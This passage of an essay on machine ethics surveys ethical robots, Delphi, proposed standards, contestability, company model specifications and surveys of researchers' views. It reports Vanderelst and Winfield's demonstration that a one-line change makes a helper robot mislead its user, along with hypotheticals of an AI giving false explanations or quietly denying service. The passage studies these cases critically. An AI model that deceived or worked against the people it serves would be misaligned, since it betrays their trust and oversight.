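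Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use the design, since researchers get little or no feedback on such projects after handing them in. The design was meant to hold people accountable as well as control the machine. It included a message to military lawyers, who would review what had happened, and Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He told Robohub that he has since developed a version for health care. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a way to assess whether a weapon is legally and ethically ready for use.

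### Two robots and a hole

Winfield tested his ideas on real robots. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a small wheeled robot, A, that had to cross an arena without entering a square that stood for a hole. A second robot, H, represented a human who could not see the hole and was heading straight for it.

Robot A had what the team called a consequence engine, a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Twice a second, the engine tried out about 30 possible movements, looked ten seconds ahead, and estimated how dangerous the result would be for each robot. In a simplified example, 0 means safe, 4 means a gentle collision and 10 means falling into the hole:

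| What A does | Danger to A | Danger to H |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 0 | 10 |
| Goes straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turns right, into H's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stands still | 0 | 10 |

A robot programmed only to protect itself would stand still or turn left. Winfield's team added a rule that A does whatever is safest for itself unless its choice affects the human's safety, in which case it does whatever is least dangerous for the human. In this example, A turns right, and the worst that happens is a bump. In the experiment, A intercepted H every time and then continued on its way.

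The team then added a second stand-in for a human, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two robots 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there had been time to save at least one. Winfield (2014) explained in a blog post that A sometimes started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned towards that one, and lost so much time that both reached the hole. It recalculated twice a second, and nothing in its program made it stick to a choice. Its successes depended partly on luck, because no two runs began in quite the same way and A did better when it happened to detect one robot's danger well before the other's. Winfield had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

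The failures attracted more attention than the rescues. *Ethical trap* (2015), a press item on Georgia Tech's website, has a headline about a robot "paralysed by choice of who to save" and describes Winfield as stunned by the robot's response. Winfield himself had written that the robot "dithers" and "changes its mind". When a reader objected that it had no mind to change, he agreed that he had anthropomorphised the robot too much.

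Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky, who had earlier written about programs that rewrite themselves, thought this publicity was misleading. In 2017 they accepted that computers make decisions, but argued that a decision is an ethical one only if it is part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise. Winfield's robot learned nothing from letting two others fall into the hole, and would do the same the next day. They thought it needed to be made more capable rather than more ethical.

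They are right about the dithering. A rule such as "once you have started towards someone, keep going" would have saved one robot in many of the failed runs, and nobody needs a theory of ethics to write it. But even a faster and steadier robot could sometimes save only one of two people. Which one it should save is an ethical question, as Winfield recognized when he declined to answer it. Their test of an ethical decision is also demanding. A man who has been honest all his life may learn nothing from returning one more lost wallet, but returning it is still ethical.

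Winfield's claims about the robot were more modest than the headlines. He and his colleagues called it "minimally ethical" and said that an ethicist might not accept it as ethical in any formal sense. When the magazine Elektor asked whether a robot that makes no moral judgements can be ethical, he answered that being programmed to behave ethically does not rule out being ethical. He said that his robots differ from adults in that they cannot choose whether to behave ethically.

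### Turning a helper into a cheat

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated that a robot that can work out how to help someone can also work out how to harm them. They used a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Two small humanoid robots played a woman and her robot assistant, and two marked spots on the floor represented the cups. Only the assistant knew which spot was correct. It could do nothing, go to either spot itself, or point to either spot, and it assumed that the woman would go wherever it pointed.

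For each of these five actions, the assistant predicted where the woman would end up and calculated a score, *q*, from her distance *d* to the wrong spot:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

If she ends up on the wrong spot, *d* is 0 and *q* is about 0.08, but a metre away from it *q* is almost 1. The assistant therefore waved her towards the right spot when she headed for the wrong one, and left her alone when she was already heading the right way.

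Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of the program. When the assistant used the score for its own position instead of hers, it ignored her and went to the winning spot itself. When it used her score with the sign reversed, it ranked outcomes where she lost above those where she won. Although it gained nothing by this, it pointed her to the wrong spot if she was going the right way, and did nothing if she was already going wrong.

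People can misuse any machine, including one with no ethical programming. An ethical robot adds a risk because it has to model what people want and whom they trust in order to help them. A care robot that records which reminders an old man follows would be useful to someone who wanted to steal from him. A robot designed only to sell him things would pose the same risk, so the danger comes from the robot's information about people and not from its ethics.

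Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the rules had changed. They thought this would not stop a determined hacker, and that only laws and regulation could prevent misuse. They saw robots as tools and held that people must always be responsible for how robots behave. Winfield later wrote in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he now seriously doubted whether anyone should build ethical decision making into driverless cars.

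Sharkey, who reviewed all three projects in 2017, found them disappointingly narrow. Each machine handled one kind of situation, and its programmers had in effect already decided what it would do. She suggested that Arkin's governor and Winfield's robots were closer to Moor's cash machine than to explicit ethical agents. Her criticism seems right about the governor's table, but it is less fair to MedEthEx, which applies a general principle to cases nobody entered in advance, although only for one dilemma.

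### Learning from a million judgements

Other researchers hoped to avoid this narrowness by having machines learn from how people talk about right and wrong. In an early attempt that Sharkey describes, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison collected stories in which someone fetches medicine from a pharmacy, and rewarded a simulated character for following the steps in them. The character learned not to steal the medicine. Riedl and Harrison thought a machine might one day learn a culture's values from all its stories, but they had tested only this one scenario.

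Delphi, released in October 2021 by Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, was much broader in scope. They trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements that people had made about everyday situations, many of them collected from paid online workers in the United States. A user could type in a short description of almost any act and receive a verdict. Delphi classified helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad, though both descriptions begin with the same words. People who checked its answers agreed with up to 92.1 per cent of them. The figure for GPT-3, a larger model without this training, was 52.3 per cent. Jiang and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not by itself give them human values.

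Jiang's team put Delphi on a website, where the public's questions were often stranger than those in the test. Even if the figure of 92.1 per cent had held for these questions, 79 in every thousand answers would have been bad. Users soon found that they could sometimes get an approving answer about a terrible act by adding that it would make everyone happy.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), argued that Delphi had a more basic problem than such mistakes. It was trained on what some people happened to think, but its answers were phrased as verdicts on what is right. Adding up the opinions of online workers does not turn them into moral truths, and it may only repeat the prejudices of the majority. Users also could not argue with Delphi or hold it to account for a bad answer. Talat and colleagues wanted machine ethics to focus on making the technology people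 already use transparent, democratic and accountable.

Jiang and colleagues rewrote their paper in response to the debate. They now stressed that Delphi described people's moral judgements and was not an authority on morality, and they acknowledged its biases and inconsistencies. They also defended the project, arguing that companies had already given millions of people AI systems that make decisions with moral consequences, and that such systems did worse without any moral training. They added that even an imperfect Delphi might be useful inside another system, for example to steer a story-writing program away from harmful content.

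Saying that Delphi only describes people's opinions is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not quite fit the product. When a user asks about lying to a friend, an accurate description of opinion would be "most of the people we asked thought this was wrong", not "it's wrong". If Delphi were used inside another system, its verdicts would also be harder to challenge, because the people affected might never see them.

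### Standards for machines that nobody can read

Someone who disagrees with MedEthEx can read its rule and say which part is mistaken, but nobody can do this with a large language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one set by hand. Brophy (2025) argues in *Black Box Deployed* that older standards for artificial moral agents, such as full transparency and strict consistency, therefore no longer work, and proposes ten new ones.

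Most of the ten concern what a system does. It should act in line with widely accepted moral principles, notice what matters in a particular situation, and keep to its values despite biases in its data. It should resist attempts to trick it and deserve trust. People should be able to correct it and understand some of its reasoning. It should be able to work independently within ethical limits, respect people's disagreements about ethics, and show some moral imagination.

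Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and speaks of systems that "simulate" moral agency. He sets aside the question of who is responsible for what they do, though he thinks designers, companies and regulators probably share that responsibility. He is concerned with whether a system can be shown, before anyone deploys it, to behave reliably as a human moral agent would. This continues the programme of Allen and colleagues, although they left open whether such machines might really be moral agents.

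Brophy's treatment of explanations is the most questionable part of his account. He accepts that the reasons a model gives may have nothing to do with how it reached its decision, but he thinks they can still justify the decision if people can understand them and they appeal to sound moral considerations. A false explanation can meet this standard and still be useless for predicting what the machine will do next. Suppose a driverless bus skips two stops while a passenger is having a heart attack, and explains that it was hurrying to a hospital. If it really skipped them because it was running late, the explanation still justifies what it did. But the transport company will expect it to do the same for the next sick passenger, and it may not. Brophy admits that researchers cannot yet measure several of his criteria precisely, and calls them partly aspirational.

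### Reasons and a moral judge

Lisa Dargasz took almost the opposite approach and tried to build a learning machine whose reasons people can read. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) points out that engineers who teach ethics through the reward alone have in effect chosen a moral theory in which only consequences count.

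In Dargasz's simulation, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walking on the bridge sometimes fall into the river, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent may also knock someone in as it crosses. Dargasz gave the agent a separate module that holds moral reasons as simple rules. One rule is that the agent ought to rescue a person who is in the water, and another is that it ought not to push a person off the bridge. The module can also rank the rules, in case the agent cannot obey both.

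The agent learns these rules from a "moral judge". If it carries on with its delivery while someone drowns, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the agent adds the rule. The judge could be a group of people with a stake in the system, though in the experiments it was another program. Once the module has worked out what the agent ought to do, one part of the system blocks any movement that would push someone off the bridge, and another, which has learned how to rescue people, carries out any rescue.

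A reader can therefore trace each duty to the fact that led to it, which was impossible with Delphi. The ranking of duties may still be wrong. Dargasz says that if an agent had learned to put rescue first, and so pushed one person off the bridge to save another, its reasoning would arguably be sound. Many people would be horrified, but they would know which rule to change.

However, the rules would not have solved Winfield's problem. If two people are in the water, the same rule applies to both, and ranking it above another rule does not help the agent choose whom to save. The agent would need to consider how likely each rescue is to succeed, and Dargasz discusses her approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness.

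### Letting people object

Dargasz's judge corrects the agent, but someone the agent has treated badly may want to complain herself. In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz sets out five grounds for challenging a machine's moral decision. Suppose a hospital's program puts a man near the bottom of the waiting list for a kidney. He could object that the decision was unethical, for example because it broke a rule against discrimination. He could show that it was based on wrong facts, such as an old test result. He could complain that nobody can explain the decision, or that the program does not work in practice as its makers intended. He could also object that no doctor can overrule it.

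Aijaz considers the last ground the most important because she thinks human decisions must take precedence over the machine's. She also asks how far the harm spreads, whether to one person, a family, society or the whole world, and at what stage of the machine's development the challenge comes. The challenger gives each of these a number, but Aijaz offers no fixed scale, so the numbers reflect only the challenger's own judgment of how serious the matter is.

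This answers part of what Talat and colleagues wanted, since a patient could use it without first deciding whether the program is a moral agent. It would work best for decisions that people can reverse, such as the man's place on the list. It would not help a pedestrian when a car is about to hit her. Aijaz recognises that there may be no time to object in medicine or war, that a machine may make millions of decisions before anyone contests one, and that the law often provides no clear way to contest them. Letting people make the final decision also does not guarantee a better one. If a doctor overrules the program because the man is rude, the patient above him on the list may want to contest the doctor's decision.

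### What AI companies have adopted

AI companies seldom call their products artificial moral agents, but some now do much of what machine ethicists proposed. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution", a statement of how Claude should act and why. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be good, wise and virtuous, and cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its theorising. It wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, as a mature adult would. The company also says that it takes full responsibility for its own actions and does not know whether Claude is a moral patient. Anthropic therefore applies much of the language of moral agency to Claude without claiming that Claude can replace the company as the party responsible for what happens.

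A model trained in values this broad may still be narrow, though in a different way from the one Sharkey complained of. MedEthEx could deal with only one dilemma. A language model can discuss any moral problem, but it might apply what it has learned about honesty in one setting and not in another. We would then hesitate to call it honest, as we would with a nurse who told the truth only on the ward where she trained.

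OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave, including whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build products with the model, then those of the person using it. In 2006, Allen and colleagues had asked whether a good robot should rush to help a stranger if this delayed its work for its owner, and whether the owner should be able to change that setting. Under OpenAI's ranking, the owner could change it unless OpenAI's rules or the robot manufacturer's rules forbade it.

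A model would be an artificial moral agent by van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition if it reasoned from the values in Anthropic's constitution when nobody had told it what to do, because those values cover more than safety. But its makers could not inspect it the way the early builders could inspect their machines. If Arkin's governor had approved an attack on a hospital, an engineer could have looked for the missing prohibition. If a language model that runs a clinic's appointments quietly stops offering them to patients who often miss theirs, there may be no instruction or rule that caused it. The clinic would have to ask the company how it had trained and tested the model, and even good results in those tests would not guarantee that the model behaved well in the clinic.

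## What surveys and reviews show about researchers' views

Published arguments are a poor guide to what researchers believe, because those who think the idea of a moral machine is silly may never write about it, and those who defended it in a paper may have changed their minds. The best evidence comes from a survey by Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*. Adam Poulsen is the care-robot researcher who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins.

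### Ranking statements

Martinho's team collected 203 statements about artificial moral agents, 167 from academic articles and 36 from popular ones. They cut these to 45, aiming for a wide range of opinion, clear wording and no repetition. Of these, 14 are about whether to develop such machines, 18 about how to design them, 8 about whether they could be moral agents, and 5 about the future.

Between June and December 2020 the team invited 277 scholars to take the survey, and 50 finished it. Each had published at least once on the ethics of AI. They included machine ethicists, robot ethicists and ethicists of technology, so the results apply to people who write on AI ethics, not to AI researchers in general.

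The team used Q-methodology, a way of finding groups of people who see a subject alike. Each participant had to place all 45 statements on a grid running from −5 (most disagree) to +5 (most agree), with three places at each end and seven in the middle. Participants therefore had to rank the statements against each other and could not strongly agree with all of them, as they could in an ordinary survey. The team then compared whole rankings, grouped the people whose rankings were similar, and calculated a typical ranking for each group.

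### Five perspectives

Five groups emerged, and 42 of the 50 rankings fitted one of them closely enough to help define it.

Supporters of the first perspective, "Machine Ethics: The Way Forward" (13 rankings), think that machines capable of ethical reasoning are unavoidable and that building them will help us understand morality better. Supporters of "Ethical Verification: Safe and Sufficient" (9) deny that technological progress requires artificial morality, and want people to check that machines are transparent, accountable and predictable. Supporters of the third, "Morally Uncertain Machines" (8), fear that a very capable machine could threaten human survival merely by being indifferent to human values. They want machines to be uncertain about morality, so that none commits to the wrong principles. Supporters of "Human Exceptionalism" (9) think computers lack the understanding and free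 will that moral agency requires. Supporters of "Machine Objectivism" (3) expect machines to be better moral agents than we are, because nothing tempts or upsets them.

The table shows how the typical member of each group ranked six statements on which the groups disagree. The scores come from the study's supplement, *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*.

| Statement (shortened) | Way Forward | Safe and Sufficient | Morally Uncertain | Human Exceptionalism | Machine Objectivism |
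|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm | −4 | +5 | −4 | +5 | −3 |
| Machines should be fundamentally uncertain about morality | −5 | +1 | +4 | −2 | −4 |
| Computers lack the understanding that moral agency requires | −2 | −2 | −3 | +5 | −5 |
| Programs have no free will, so can never be independent moral agents | −5 | −3 | −5 | +4 | −5 |
| We need safe, law-abiding machines, not full ethical agents | −3 | +3 | −2 | +4 | −3 |
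| Machines will be better moral agents than humans | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | +4 |

The Safe and Sufficient group is closer to Human Exceptionalism than their names suggest. We can measure how alike two groups' rankings are by multiplying their scores for each of the 45 statements, adding up the products and dividing by 360, the total for two identical rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Safe and Sufficient and Human Exceptionalism, the products add up to 211, which gives 0.59. For The Way Forward and Human Exceptionalism, they add up to −26, which gives −0.07.

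The two sceptical groups both doubt that ethics can be turned into an algorithm, and both would settle for safe machines. But the Safe and Sufficient group rejects the two statements that machines cannot be moral agents because they lack free will or understanding. One member wrote that computers able to take moral action autonomously and deliberately should count as moral agents. A scholar can therefore share van Wynsberghe and Robbins's doubts about building moral machines without accepting Johnson's reasons for thinking them impossible.

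### What nearly everyone accepts or rejects

Five statements fall on the side of agreement in all five typical rankings: machines are a long way from replacing human judgement in difficult moral situations; machines need moral competence because we cannot know what they will do in new situations; designers should do more than prevent unethical behaviour; machines should be able to infer the goals and desires of those around them; and some machines may come to have too much agency for us to regard them as simple tools.

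The only statement that all five groups disagree with is that safety features, codes of conduct, certification and limits on where machines operate are enough to ensure that machines will not hurt people. Even the Safe and Sufficient group puts it at −2. This result does not necessarily count against van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who recommend measures of this kind, because the statement is stronger than their position. One participant compared machines to airliners, which still sometimes crash even though better safety practices have made them much less dangerous. Someone could reject the statement for that reason and still think that giving machines moral reasoning would not help. The statement about safe, law-abiding machines is a better test of the dispute, and it splits the groups three to two.

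Some well-known ideas got little support. Four groups reject the claim that existing moral theories forbid us to create moral machines, which was roughly Tonkens's worry, and the Human Exceptionalism group scores it 0. No group gives a positive score to basing machine ethics on Ross's duties, as the Andersons did. Only the Machine Objectivism group gives a positive score to using a moral Turing test, and that score is just +1.

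The worry about scapegoats also scored lower than its prominence in the literature would suggest. The statement that machines should not be considered moral agents, because people will use them to avoid responsibility, scored −3, 0, −2, +2 and +1. But a person may share the worry and still not think it settles whether a machine is a moral agent. One participant who ranked the statement low explained that they would still be responsible for a household robot after teaching it how to behave.

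### When a statement means two things

Martinho and colleagues report some consensus, outside Human Exceptionalism, that moral agency does not require free will. They suspect this reflects who took part, since a fair number of philosophers believe in a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism.

The participants' comments suggest another explanation. The statement about free will combines two claims, that programs have none and that moral agency requires it, so people can reject the statement by denying either one. Some wrote that free will is irrelevant. Others argued that humans may also lack free will but are still moral agents. But one wrote that if people have free will under some definition, a program could have it under the same definition. That participant may well think free will is necessary for moral agency, but expects machines to be capable of it. The ranking does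 not distinguish between these quite different positions in the philosophy of action.

The statement about moral uncertainty caused a clearer misunderstanding. One person in the Morally Uncertain group took it to mean that a machine should not be sure which moral principles are correct, because people disagree about them so much. Several people in other groups seem to have taken it to mean that the machine would have no morals. One of them rejected it, saying that driverless cars "cannot be indifferent to morality", but the Morally Uncertain group would agree with that. The scores of +4 and −5 therefore exaggerate how far apart the two sides are.

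### Types of opinion and their popularity

The survey cannot show how common each view is among researchers, so the 13 rankings behind The Way Forward and the 3 behind Machine Objectivism do not mean that the first view is about four times as common. The method requires a varied set of participants, and the researchers did not draw a random sample, but began with authors they had found in the literature and followed leads from there to others. People with strong opinions were probably also more likely to spend 20 minutes sorting statements. If nine-tenths of the field held the first view, a survey like this might still have found the same five groups.

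Two of the 13 rankings behind the perspective called The Way Forward came with identical comments, so one person may have answered twice. Another participant noticed afterwards that they had placed a statement at −5 that belonged at +5. Neither problem casts much doubt on whether the perspective exists, but such small errors would matter much more if the study were counting how many researchers hold each view rather than identifying the views.

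The number of groups, five, is also partly the researchers' choice. They tried several numbers and chose the smallest for which every group had at least three defining rankings and only one had exactly three. Not everyone in a group holds its typical view. One member of the group "Human Exceptionalism: Machines Cannot Moralize" wrote that there is no reason in principle why machines could not become full moral agents.

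The survey is also old for such a fast-changing field. One participant had recently become less optimistic because they found GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so disappointing. Of the five points of agreement, the one about how far machines have to go is the most likely to have weakened since.

### What the reviews leave out

Literature reviews cover more people than the survey does, but they count papers rather than people, and each leaves out a large part of the field.

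In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 machines that had been built or specified in enough detail to build. Fifteen papers used ethics based on duties or rules and nine used ethics based on consequences, while none relied on virtue ethics alone. These counts do not show that computer scientists reject virtue ethics. Tolmeijer's team suggest that rules are easy to encode, whereas a theory about character is hard to turn into a program. The counts also include several papers by the same researchers, such as the Andersons, who wrote four of the 15 papers on duties.

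The reviewers considered classifying the machines by how much agency they had, but dropped the idea, partly because the people who built the machines rarely discussed it. They also wrote "ethical machine" instead of "moral agent", since philosophers dispute what an agent is. This suggests that many builders have neither accepted nor rejected the claim that their machines are moral agents, because they did not need an answer to do their work. A later review by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), *Computational Machine Ethics*, describes the field as one that brings moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making, which is the reasoning sense of "moral agent".

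*Artificial Moral Agents*, a review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, leaves out technical work to concentrate on philosophical arguments. A single reviewer searched Google Scholar for three phrases and followed the citations, which produced 13 papers. Three were older works that mainly define the term "artificial moral agent". Of the other ten, published between 2017 and 2024, the review classes one as in favour of developing such agents (Formosa and Ryan), two as against (Sharkey, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins) and seven as neutral.

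Ten papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, and "neutral" here means only that a paper takes no side on whether to build the machines. Two of the seven neutral papers take nearly opposite positions on whether a machine can be answerable. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski argue that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility at all, while Tigard thinks we can already hold machines responsible in some ways.

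A third neutral paper is a 2020 review by Cervantes and colleagues. According to Reiter and colleagues, it defines an artificial moral agent as software or a robot that can behave morally or at least avoid behaving immorally. A cash machine might meet that definition. The review also finds that AI has a long way to go before it can replace human judgement in complex situations, and all five of Martinho's groups hold a similar view. This finding is compatible with the broad definition, since a machine can avoid doing wrong in a narrow job without being able to handle a hard case.

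### Counting citations

By March 2026, Scopus, a database of academic publications, had recorded 716 citations of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, the paper in which Floridi and Sanders argued for mindless morality. That is about 33 a year, which makes the paper one that anyone writing on the subject is expected to address. The total does not show how many researchers agree with it, because it includes citations by critics such as Johnson and Miller, who cite the paper to refute it.

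Many papers that cite Floridi and Sanders's theory neither support nor oppose it. Reiter's team, for example, use its three criteria to define an artificial moral agent, then conclude that full moral autonomy for machines remains problematic. To learn from citations how researchers received the theory, someone would have to read a random sample of the citing papers and sort them into those that accept it, reject it, borrow a definition or only mention it.

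### Newer surveys

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked philosophers or AI researchers directly whether a machine can be a moral agent. Recent studies mostly measure how other people perceive machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems higher on moral agency than on mental ability. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies and found that people are more likely to see a machine as a moral agent if, for example, it behaves in human-like ways. These findings are relevant to whether people will blame machines, but they don't show what researchers think.

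*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 582 AI researchers in May 2024, includes the closest thing to a direct question about artificial moral agency. About 230 of the researchers considered a case in which they were confident that an AI system had experiences of its own. Seventy-four per cent of this group agreed that the system should be held accountable for its actions, and 13 per cent disagreed. The figures are rough because only about 6 per cent of the researchers invited took part. The question also assumes that the system has experiences, which Himma and Véliz say are missing. Someone could therefore answer yes while believing either that a machine must have experiences to be accountable or that experiences make no difference.

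Another question in the survey was whether an AI system would need to have experiences to be as fair a judge as a skilled human. Sixty-one per cent of the researchers who answered it thought it would not, while 33 per cent thought it would. Among the American public, the figures were almost exactly reversed. Most of these researchers, then, do not think a machine has to feel anything to do a job that calls for good moral judgement, though the question did not cover whether such a judge would be a moral agent.

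The answers about accountability seem to conflict with those about freedom. Only 29 per cent of the researchers thought an AI system with experiences should be able to act freely without being under the control of others. If accountability means deserving blame, it seems unfair to demand it of a being that others control. But Dreksler and colleagues did not define the word, and some researchers may have used it only in Floridi and Sanders's sense, that people may correct the system or shut it down when it does harm.
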